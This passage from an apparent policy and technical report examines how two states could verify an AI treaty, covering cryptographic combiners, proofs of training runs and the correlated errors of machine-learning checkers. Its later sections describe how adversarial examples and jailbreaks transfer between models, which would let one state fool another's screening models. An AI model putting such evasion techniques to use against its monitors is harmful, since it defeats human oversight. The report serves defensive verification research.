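Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing that goes into research on making AI more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. This rule covers the search for better algorithms, which a limit on single training runs does not. But people could dispute which activities count as such research, and Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to that question. They consider the basic version of the rule too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger auditing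 could hold the error to about 6%.

Even with several rules, the same experts would probably decide which abilities are dangerous and set all the limits accordingly, so no rule would cover a danger they overlooked. Much of the evidence would also come from the same logs.

### Rules that can be revised

An outdated rule needs revision, and California has planned for it. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the task as recommending definitions that fit developers who really are at the frontier. Officials can therefore compare the number with the purpose recorded in the law. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

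The department can only advise. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, and McCandlish expects this might affect Anthropic more than most developers. In November, experts convened by the governor went further and proposed baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

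*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to decide when to revise rules. Regulators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave society exposed. Revising a treaty also requires both states' consent, and once State A has found a way to build powerful models under the limit, it has a reason to vote against lowering it. The two states could avoid this by agreeing at the start that the limit falls every year unless both vote to keep it.

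If the limit fell to a third of its value each year, it would be about 1.2 × 10^22 operations after four years. A dozen Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could exceed it in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring known data centers and tracking new chips to still work at lower limits, but they expect finding hidden chips to become infeasible. They report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, and they did not examine whether consumer graphics chips could be used for violations. All three of State B's layers sit in data centers it knows about, so none of them would detect a run on a dozen hidden chips. Before they sign, the two states should therefore work out the lowest limit they can verify and agree on what will replace it once dangerous models need less computing than that.

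## Can cryptographic schemes be combined so that one sound scheme is enough?

Cryptographers can often join two schemes into one that stays secure if at least one of them is secure. They call such a construction a combiner. State B could use combiners to protect its messages, its records of State A's network traffic, and the proofs it receives about State A's training runs.

### What a combiner guarantees

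*On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) defines a (k, n)-robust combiner as a construction that takes n candidate schemes for a task and performs the task securely if at least k of them are secure. A (1, 2)-robust combiner therefore needs only one of its two candidates to be secure. Amir Herzberg had studied the same idea under the name "tolerant constructions".

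The simplest example uses one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Given two candidates, fA and fB, the combined function takes two separate inputs and puts the results side by side:

F(x, y) = fA(x) | fB(y).

Suppose fA is sound but someone has a method for reversing F. To reverse a value of fA, they could pick any y, attach fB(y), and apply the method. The answer would include a suitable x. Since nobody can reverse fA, no such method exists. The argument works even if fB is worthless, and whether or not the two functions' weaknesses are correlated.

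Voting among program versions has no such proof, and it needs a majority of the versions to be right. State B's rule of investigating any alarm is closer to a combiner, because the whole stack would detect every violation if one layer did. But nobody expects any layer to do that, while some cryptographic schemes have resisted every practical attack for decades.

The chance that at least one scheme stays secure still depends on how correlated their failures are. A large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most older internet connections, so combining the two would not help against such a computer.

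A combiner may also need both schemes to work, even though only one has to be secure. If one scheme gives two computers different keys, their combined keys will differ too. Harnik and colleagues suggest testing an unfamiliar scheme first. A scheme that passes 10,000 random trials, for example, almost certainly works at least 99% of the time, and an error-correcting code can correct the remaining disagreements.

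### Hybrid key exchange

Two computers use a key exchange to agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. In the type described here, one computer publishes a public key. The other uses it to produce a secret and a ciphertext, and only the first computer can recover the secret from the ciphertext. A hybrid runs two different exchanges, which produce secrets s1 and s2 and ciphertexts c1 and c2. It then hashes all four values to get the final key:

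K = H(s1, s2, c1, c2).

If H behaves like a random function, someone who has learned s2 but not s1 still knows nothing about K.

A simpler method is to XOR the two secrets, which means writing 1 wherever their bits differ and 0 wherever they match. This protects against an attacker who only listens, but it can fail against a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker sends ciphertexts to the receiver and learns the resulting keys.

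Suppose s1 is 1010 and s2 is 0110, so K is 1100. The attacker has recorded c1 and c2 but knows neither secret. The attacker makes a new ciphertext for the second scheme, choosing one whose secret, 0011, they know, and sends it with the recorded c1. The receiver calculates 1010 XOR 0011, which is 1001. If the attacker learns this result, XORing it with 0011 gives s1. Repeating the attack with c2 and a new ciphertext for the first scheme gives s2, and XORing s1 with s2 gives K. The attack works even if both schemes are secure.

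Hashing prevents this because the receiver's answer to the altered message reveals nothing about K. The hash has to cover the ciphertexts as well as the secrets because a broken scheme may let an attacker turn c2 into a different ciphertext with the same secret. If H covered only s1 and s2, the receiver would calculate the same K from the altered message and might reveal it.

Encrypting a message with one scheme and then another has a similar limit. *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners* proves that this is a robust combiner against attackers who choose the messages to be encrypted. It is not robust against attackers who can keep submitting ciphertexts for decryption and adapting them to the results.

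The best-known case for hybrids is SIKE, a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2022, the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for new standards. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Experts had been studying the underlying method since 2011.

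Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, but they paired it with X25519, an established elliptic-curve key exchange. SIKE has since been broken, but someone who recorded those connections would still have to break X25519 to read them. If the test had used SIKE alone, the attack on SIKE would be enough to read the recorded traffic.

### The dispute over hybrids

Hybrids are now common. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, a NIST standard designed to resist quantum computers, usually together with an older algorithm. The most widely available hybrid pairs ML-KEM with X25519, which adds only 32 bytes in each direction to the more than 1,000 that ML-KEM uses.

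The main objection to hybrids is complexity. A hybrid needs more code, which can contain more bugs, and its users may have to change systems again when they retire the older half. The US National Security Agency (NSA) long advised against hybrids. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein disagrees and, in a series of posts that includes cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), objects to internet standards that would use ML-KEM alone. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) also recommended hybrids where possible, after a researcher announced an attack on lattice-based cryptography, the family ML-KEM belongs to. Reviewers soon found a fatal error in the attack, but it could have turned out to be valid.

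In December 2026, the older half of the usual hybrid came into doubt. US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged a faster move to algorithms that resist quantum computers. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by this advice because those algorithms are relatively new.

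The agencies did not name the weakened algorithms. Based on the NSA's list of methods to look for, Valsorda (2026) infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays Schneier's report that a reliable source called one such curve, P-256, broken. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if any attack on it is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical.

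Valsorda also notes that the NSA now accepts hybrid key exchange, contrary to its earlier advice, because the most widely available replacement is a hybrid. If Valsorda is right about the curves, that hybrid is now about as strong as ML-KEM alone. This supports critics who saw the older half as a burden, but it also shows why two schemes are safer than one, since nobody knew in advance which half would come into doubt.

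State B should therefore pair schemes that rely on different mathematics, and should not assume that the older scheme is safer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, encourages such hybrids and recommends systems in which a broken scheme can be replaced quickly. ML-KEM could be paired with HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes and which NIST selected as a backup in 2025.

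### Attacks found with AI in 2026

The December discoveries followed several months of attacks found with AI. In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reported that AI agents had found failures in eight published constructions. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026).

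| Target | What the attack exploits | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a candidate signature scheme (July) | A symmetry in the lattice it uses | Breaking the smallest keys takes 2^38 steps instead of 2^64 |
| AES encryption, cut from 10 rounds to 7 (July) | A better way to search stored calculations | 200 to 800 times faster, but still impractical |
| Eight published constructions (August) | Errors in how they use their mathematical assumptions | They fail to deliver what their designers claimed |
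| Module lattices, the basis of ML-KEM (November) | Their algebraic structure | None so far, as it needs a quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations |
| Probably 256-bit elliptic curves (December) | Withheld | No immediate threat to the public, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

The December findings do not affect NIST's new standards, according to Anthropic. HAWK's designers have withdrawn their scheme.

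Most of these attacks affect one scheme or one family, which a combiner protects against. A more general result could affect both schemes in a hybrid. CIRG mentions new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. A discovery outside cryptography can therefore weaken cryptographic schemes, possibly several at once.

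AI also lets one attacker search for weaknesses in many schemes. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team attacked HAWK using a different mathematical approach and another model, GPT-5.6. State A could use its best model to search for weaknesses in both halves of State B's hybrid, and would have no reason to publish what it found.

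### Two hash functions

Several of State B's checks fail if State A can find a collision, meaning two sets of data with the same hash. State B could hash everything with two different functions and record both hashes. A collision in the combined record would have to be a collision in both functions, so one sound function is enough. Harnik and colleagues cite early versions of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, which combined MD5 and SHA-1 for this reason. Researchers have since found collisions in each function.

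Does the second function also make a collision harder to find if both are sound? With an n-bit hash, an attacker has to try about 2^(n/2) messages before two of them match, or 2^128 for a 256-bit hash. Two 256-bit hashes together are 512 bits long, so a collision should take about 2^256 tries. In 2004 Antoine Joux showed that it can take far fewer if one of the functions is iterated, meaning that it processes a message block by block and keeps only a short running result:

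1. The attacker finds two first blocks that lead to the same running result, which takes about 2^128 tries.
2. Starting from that result, the attacker finds two second blocks that again lead to a common result, and continues until there are 128 such pairs. This takes 128 × 2^128, or 2^135, tries.
3. Choosing either block from each pair gives 2^128 different messages, all with the same first hash.
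4. Among that many messages, two will probably have the same second hash as well.

The total is about 2^136 steps, only 256 times as many as for a single function, whereas people had expected the second function to multiply the work by 2^128. A second hash function is therefore good protection in case the first one breaks, but it adds little strength if both are sound. State B needs only the protection, since 2^128 steps are already out of reach.

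The combined record is twice as long, and no general method can shorten it without losing the guarantee. XORing the two hashes would keep the record short, but if the two functions were the same, the result would always be zero and every pair of messages would collide. In 2006 Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen proved that no combiner can have a shorter output than concatenation if it calls each function once and its security proof treats them as black boxes. In 2007 Krzysztof Pietrzak extended this result to combiners that call the functions many times, showing that they can save at most a few bits. For State B, the extra length is only 32 bytes per record.

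### Two proofs of the same training run

Suppose State A wants to prove that it trained a model with the declared program and data, without revealing the data or the model's weights. State B could require a zero-knowledge proof from each of two different proof systems and accept the claim only if both are valid. State A could then prove a false claim only by forging both proofs, so one sound system is enough.

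The same arrangement makes State A's secrets less safe. State B receives both proofs, so it could learn something about the weights if either one leaks. State A could avoid this by keeping the first proof to itself and using the second system to prove that it has a valid first proof. If the second proof leaks, it can reveal only the first, which still hides the weights. But State A could now cheat if either system is unsound.

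The table assumes that each system has a 2% chance of being unsound and a 2% chance of leaking, all independently:

| Arrangement | State A can prove a false claim | State B can learn a secret |
|---|---|---|
| One proof | 2% | 2% |
| Two proofs side by side | 0.04% (both unsound) | 4% (either leaks) |
| One proof inside the other | 4% (either unsound) | 0.04% (both leak) |

Each arrangement protects one state but weakens the other's protection. In theory, cryptographers can protect both by building a proof system from commitments, which are sealed values that nobody can change, or read before they are opened. Commitment schemes have a robust combiner, which stays secure as long as one of the combined schemes is sound, but Harnik and colleagues call it highly inefficient.

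Harnik and colleagues found a similar conflict in oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two secrets and the receiver gets one of them without the sender learning which. Each party needs protection from the other. They proved that no (1, 2)-robust combiner exists if it can use the candidates only by having the parties exchange the candidates' messages in the normal way. They did build an efficient combiner that works when at least two of three candidates are secure.

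An earlier result by other researchers gives some intuition for why a third candidate helps. If an imperfect transfer fails to protect the sender with probability p and the receiver with probability q, it can be repaired exactly when p + q is less than 1. When one of two candidates is bad and one is picked at random, p and q are each 1/2, so their sum is just too high. With one bad candidate out of three, they are each 1/3 and the sum is 2/3. That result assumes that the two kinds of failure are uncorrelated, which a combiner cannot assume, so Harnik and colleagues needed a separate proof.

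Two parties' protection can depend on different assumptions, and *Robuster Combiners for Oblivious Transfer* uses this to build stronger combiners. States could use it too, because some proof systems hide secrets even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. If both of State A's proof systems are of this kind, no mathematical discovery can make them leak, and requiring a second proof adds only the risk of programming errors. This matters because State A's weights may stay sensitive for years, while a proof only needs to be unforgeable when State B accepts it.

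For soundness, the two systems should rely on different mathematics. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, find that most provers for large models belong to a family that uses elliptic-curve commitments. Valsorda notes that the NSA's list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which some of these commitments need. A hash-based proof system avoids elliptic curves, so it would complement a curve-based system better than a second curve-based one would. State B should still check the last step of the hash-based system, because developers sometimes wrap a hash-based proof inside a curve-based one to make it shorter, and the result is then sound only if both proof systems are.

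### A proof plus hardware attestation

Proofs are still too slow to generate to cover a whole training run. According to Xia and colleagues, proving that a model with 13 billion parameters processed one text takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a finished model takes two to four minutes on a data-center GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Verifying a proof usually takes seconds or less.

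If the same ratio held for training from scratch, proving a run of 10^24 operations would take about 10^27 operations. State A could instead commit to the whole run and then prove only the steps that State B picks at random. In a run of a million steps, 100 proofs would add about 10% to the computing, and using two proof systems would raise this to about 20%. If 1% of the steps were false, State B would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.99^100). If 5% were false, the chance would be over 99%.

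Attestation takes much less computation than a proof and can cover every step, but State B has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's secret key, and researchers have extracted such keys from some processors. Requiring both a proof and an attestation gives State B a combiner for the steps it picks, because State A would have to forge both to pass off a false step. The other steps depend on the chip alone. Requiring both also weakens secrecy, because if State B's intelligence service had a backdoor in the chip, it might read the weights there even if the proof hid them.

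The proof and the attestation must also cover the same computation. Xia and colleagues explain that the provers they measured convert a model's numbers to whole or fixed-point numbers, whereas AI chips normally train with floating-point numbers, which round differently. The two states would have to either train in the prover's format or allow a tolerance for rounding differences, and State A could exploit that tolerance.

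Some blockchain networks that process transactions for Ethereum already require more than one proof. Taiko, for example, has required two proofs for each block, such as an attestation from Intel hardware and a zero-knowledge proof. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed accepting a result if two of three methods support it: a zero-knowledge proof, an attestation, and a period in which anyone can challenge the result. The network could then keep running if one method broke down, but one sound method would no longer be enough to stop a false result. These networks usually publish their transactions, so unlike State A, they can add proofs without worrying about secrecy.

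### What the combined schemes still share

A combiner protects against a broken scheme, but mistakes often lie elsewhere. Each failure Naskrecki found was one level above the mathematical assumption meant to support the construction. One recurring mistake was joining variable-length pieces of data without marking where each ends, so that "ab" followed by "c" looks the same as "a" followed by "bc". A hybrid that joins its secrets and ciphertexts this way could have the same flaw, however strong the two exchanges are.

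Two proofs also share the statement they prove. If that statement covers the steps State A declared but does not rule out later training, State A can prove it honestly in both systems and still break the treaty. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) gives a similar warning about computer-checked mathematics, where a proof is highly sensitive to how people formulate the theorem. The two systems can also share a design error, such as a Fiat–Shamir hash that leaves out part of the claim.

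Before State A can prove anything about a training program, a compiler has to translate the program into equations. If both proof systems use the same compiler and it omits an equation, both will accept results that the program could never produce. State B could have two teams write separate compilers, but it would again be relying on design diversity, with no proof that the compilers' mistakes differ.

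Both schemes may also get their random numbers from one generator. If State A can predict the generator's output, it can calculate both secrets in a hybrid key exchange. State B can guard against this by XORing the outputs of two generators. The result is unpredictable if either output is, provided that neither generator can adjust its output after seeing the other's. For the same reason, if the two states choose random numbers together, each should commit to its number before either state reveals its own.

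Finally, State B could require every chip log to carry two signatures based on different mathematics, so that breaking one scheme would not be enough to forge a log. But if the same chip holds both keys, a physical attack that extracts one will probably extract the other, and State A could then forge logs without breaking either scheme. The second signature would protect State B better if its key were in a separate device from a different supplier.

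## Are different machine-learning models independent checkers?

Some of State B's questions have no exact answer that a proof or a hash could confirm, such as whether a set of training data would teach a model to design weapons, or whether a data center's power use came from training or from answering users' questions. State B would probably use machine-learning models to answer such questions, and it might buy a second model from another company to check the first. Experiments suggest that the two models would often be wrong about the same inputs, and that an input made to fool one might also fool the other.

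State B could give models three jobs. A model could classify workloads from power or network readings, since training repeats similar steps for weeks while work for users rises and falls with demand. It could screen State A's code and data, which may run to trillions of words, far more than inspectors could read. It could also grade safety tests by marking the dangerous answers among thousands from another model. State B most needs a second opinion on the screening, because its other checks would not catch disguised training that the screening misses.

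### Inputs that fool more than one model

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model make a mistake. In an image, the change may be too small for a person to see. Adversarial transfer means that an input made to fool one model also fools another, so State A could develop adversarial examples on its own model without access to State B's.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found that a relatively large fraction of images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with different settings, and even networks trained on a completely separate set of images. One of several proposed explanations comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which argued that neural networks respond to small changes in a nearly linear way, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add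 up to a large change in the result. The paper argued that this also explains why the same examples fool networks with different designs and training data.

Another explanation is that models trained on similar data learn to rely on similar features. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) argues that transfer would be impossible if models relied on distinct and robust features. A third explanation concerns decision boundaries, which separate inputs that a model puts in different classes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the boundaries of different models lie close together, so a change that pushes an input across one boundary will often push it across the other. The paper also described cases in which transfer does not occur. The three explanations are compatible, since similar data could produce similar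 features, and similar features could produce similar boundaries.

### How often attacks transfer

A recent experiment measured which similarities matter most. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 models to recognize faked images of people. The models combined six network designs, two kinds of initial training and five sets of fakes. The researchers altered 2,000 fake images to get them past each model, using two methods, and then showed the altered images to the other 59 models. They compared pairs that shared one characteristic with pairs that did not, holding the other characteristics fixed:

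| What the two models share | Rise in success rate, method 1 | Rise in success rate, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22 points | 13 points |
| Initial training | 9 points | 21 points |
| Set of fakes | 3 points | 19 points |
| Broad type of design only | 4 points | 7 points |

State B might therefore gain more from a supplier that did its own initial training than from one that chose a different type of network. But the ranking depends on the attack method, which State A would choose.

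On average, an image made to fool one model fooled another 7% of the time with the first method and 20% with the second. Mamede and colleagues also found that 96% of fakes had at least one altered version, from any other model and either method, that got past the target. This fell to 64% when they left out every model that had the target's network design or had learned from all of its fakes. The 96% and 64% figures are upper limits, because an attacker without feedback from the target would not know which version to use. The restricted pool still contained models with the same initial training as the target, which the table shows can matter a great deal.

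Studies in other fields found higher averages. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), the strongest attacks on models that detect intrusions in network traffic had median success rates of 82% to 88%. That task is fairly close to classifying the data from State B's taps, though State A would have less freedom to alter its traffic, which would still have to carry a working training run. For medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of about 75% to 79% for one common type of network and 91% to 93% for another. None of these studies tested models that classify AI workloads, so State B would need its own measurements.

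### Attacks that did not transfer

Transfer sometimes fails almost completely. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) studied more than 40 models that read both text and images. Images made to get one model to answer harmful requests worked on that model but had little or no effect on others, even those that shared its language or image component. Images made to work on eight models at once did no better on a ninth. Transfer was more successful between models that differed only in small details of their training. The paper reports that serious efforts to achieve transfer mostly failed, but does not claim that it is impossible.

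Why would these models differ from ordinary image classifiers? Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish between changing a model's input and changing its internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts the input. Suppose one network converts an input x into the list φ(x) and multiplies it by weights w to get its answer. A second network rotates the list and rotates its weights to compensate. With Q for a rotation, the second network's answer is

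(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks always give the same answer, so any change to x affects both equally. But adding δ directly to the internal list changes the first network's answer by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and the list has 1,000 numbers, the change that most affects the first network has on average about 2.5% as much effect on the second.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image given to a vision-language model acts like a change to its internal representation, because developers attach the image component to a finished language model. Text is the input that all such models share. In their tests, text attacks did transfer, with success rates on other models from 0% to 100%.

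This distinction makes Schaeffer and colleagues' result less reassuring for State B. State B's two models would read the same files or power readings, and State A would alter those shared inputs. The wide range of success rates means that some pairs of models would resist a particular attack, but State B could not assume that its own pair would.

### The same ordinary mistakes

Models also share errors when nobody is trying to fool them, as when several AI coding agents used the wrong circle. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing at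 random among the wrong answers would have produced 33% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some of this excess would probably occur even between unrelated models.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. A marking model tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

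Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined this bias using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

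Nine judges then marked written answers by 39 models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation may arise because better models tend to resemble a good judge and also deserve higher marks, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. If judges behave the same way when they grade safety tests, State B's grader could be too lenient with a State A model that resembles it.

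Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions had only a slight effect on this trend. In a preliminary analysis of the causes, they found that the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture might not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

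Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while most of the weaker models were correlated at about 0.90. The studies used different model versions and tasks, so State B would have to measure a pair's correlation on the kind of data the models would screen, rather than rely on a published figure.

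### How many judges is a panel worth?

A standard formula from survey statistics expresses correlation as a loss of judges. Suppose that n judges make errors with the same variance, σ², and that every pair of judges has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent judges, it would be σ² divided by the number of judges. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

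effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and a majority of 100 people determined the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by several percentage points. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

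When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. State B should therefore be careful about treating a unanimous panel as proof. People disagree on many of Kohli's questions, but even on the easiest questions the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. The comparison favors people somewhat, because any mistake that most people made counted as the right answer.

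The three judges that Kohli's correlations would rank as most alike do not come from one company either. All of the three most similar pairs crossed company lines, with Claude and Gemini at the top. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with newer models. Judges had to pick the better of two answers, in one set of 400 general examples and another of 300 safety examples:

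| Panel | Effective number, general | Majority correct, general | Effective number, safety | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general examples, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. They were still the most accurate panel, so a high effective number does not make up for weak judges. On the safety examples, the leading models lost most of their advantage and the mixed panel did best, although the difference is small for a sample of 300. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open models' errors, hardly changed the correlation between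 the leading models' errors on the general examples. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

The effective number describes the variance of an average, but it does not determine how often all the judges fail at once. Suppose State B has three screening models that each miss 10% of forbidden data sets, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Any two models then both miss a forbidden data set with probability 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones. If State B investigates every alarm, a forbidden data set gets through only when all three models miss it. The share that all three miss could be anything from 1%, if most joint misses involve only two models, to 5.5%, if the third model misses everything that the other two both miss.

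Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few of these failures, and Chen's 95% interval is 3.0% to 8.1%. No method of voting or choosing among the 67 models' answers could have been right on more than 94.8% of the 330 problems.

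The formula also puts no bound on the effect of a deliberate attack. A panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges on ordinary data gives no protection if State A finds a data set that all eleven members accept.

### Models with a hidden relationship

Models from different companies can be closely related. On one leaderboard, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Developers often build a product by further training an existing base model, and two products with the same base may share its blind spots. Distillation can also link models from companies that have never worked together.

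Inspecting a model's training data may not reveal what the model has inherited from another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model sometimes named the cat. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and did not find it when the two models had different base models.

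The cause is disputed. The 2026 study attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method of further training that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. The spread of a preference for cats also does not show that a blind spot for disguised training data would spread in the same way. But State B could not rule out inheritance just because a supplier had filtered its data for suspicious content.

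How closely models are related also matters for deliberate attacks. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models across 380 pairings. Models with very similar internal representations always shared many weaknesses, but so did some dissimilar models. Training one model on another's harmless answers increased the weaknesses they shared. State A could therefore use its own models as a stand-in to test attacks on State B's screening model if both states' models descended from the same public model.

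State B should ask each supplier which base model it started from and whether it trained on other models' outputs. A supplier may not know the full answer, because web text includes a lot of AI-written material. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a test that needs only a model's answers. Tieman and Markou collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compressed pairs of answers together, as in a zip file. If the combined file is hardly larger than the file for one answer, the two answers share many patterns. A correction removes similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.

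On ten unrelated sets of questions, the pairs of models that this test rated most different had about half as many excess shared errors as the pairs it rated most alike. How much the answers varied in meaning had almost no effect. The test could help State B choose between two candidates for its second model, but it could not establish that models are independent, because the relationship was fairly weak and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

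### Making the checkers more different

State B could have its models trained to make different mistakes. A developer can do this by training several models together and penalizing them whenever they make the same mistake. Each model may become less accurate, but a pair of them may still miss fewer forbidden data sets. If two models each miss 10% of forbidden data sets and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of the data sets get past both. If training for diversity raised each model's miss rate to 15% but made their errors independent, only 0.15², or 2.25%, would get past both. However, the penalty applies only to the examples the developer has, and State A would look for others that both models miss.

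Making every model harder to fool can cause the models to share weaknesses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied systems that clean an image before a model classifies it, by filtering it, compressing it, or rebuilding it with a generative model. An image altered to get past one system got past the others 80% of the time on average. All the systems used the same classifier, which may have contributed, but some weaker cleaners showed little transfer even with that classifier, so it is not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also found that hardened models of different designs can share more weaknesses than a hardened model and an ordinary one of the same design. They recommend that developers explicitly aim for diversity of weaknesses. If State B gave both suppliers the same instructions for hardening their models, it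 might make the pair easier to defeat with a single trick.

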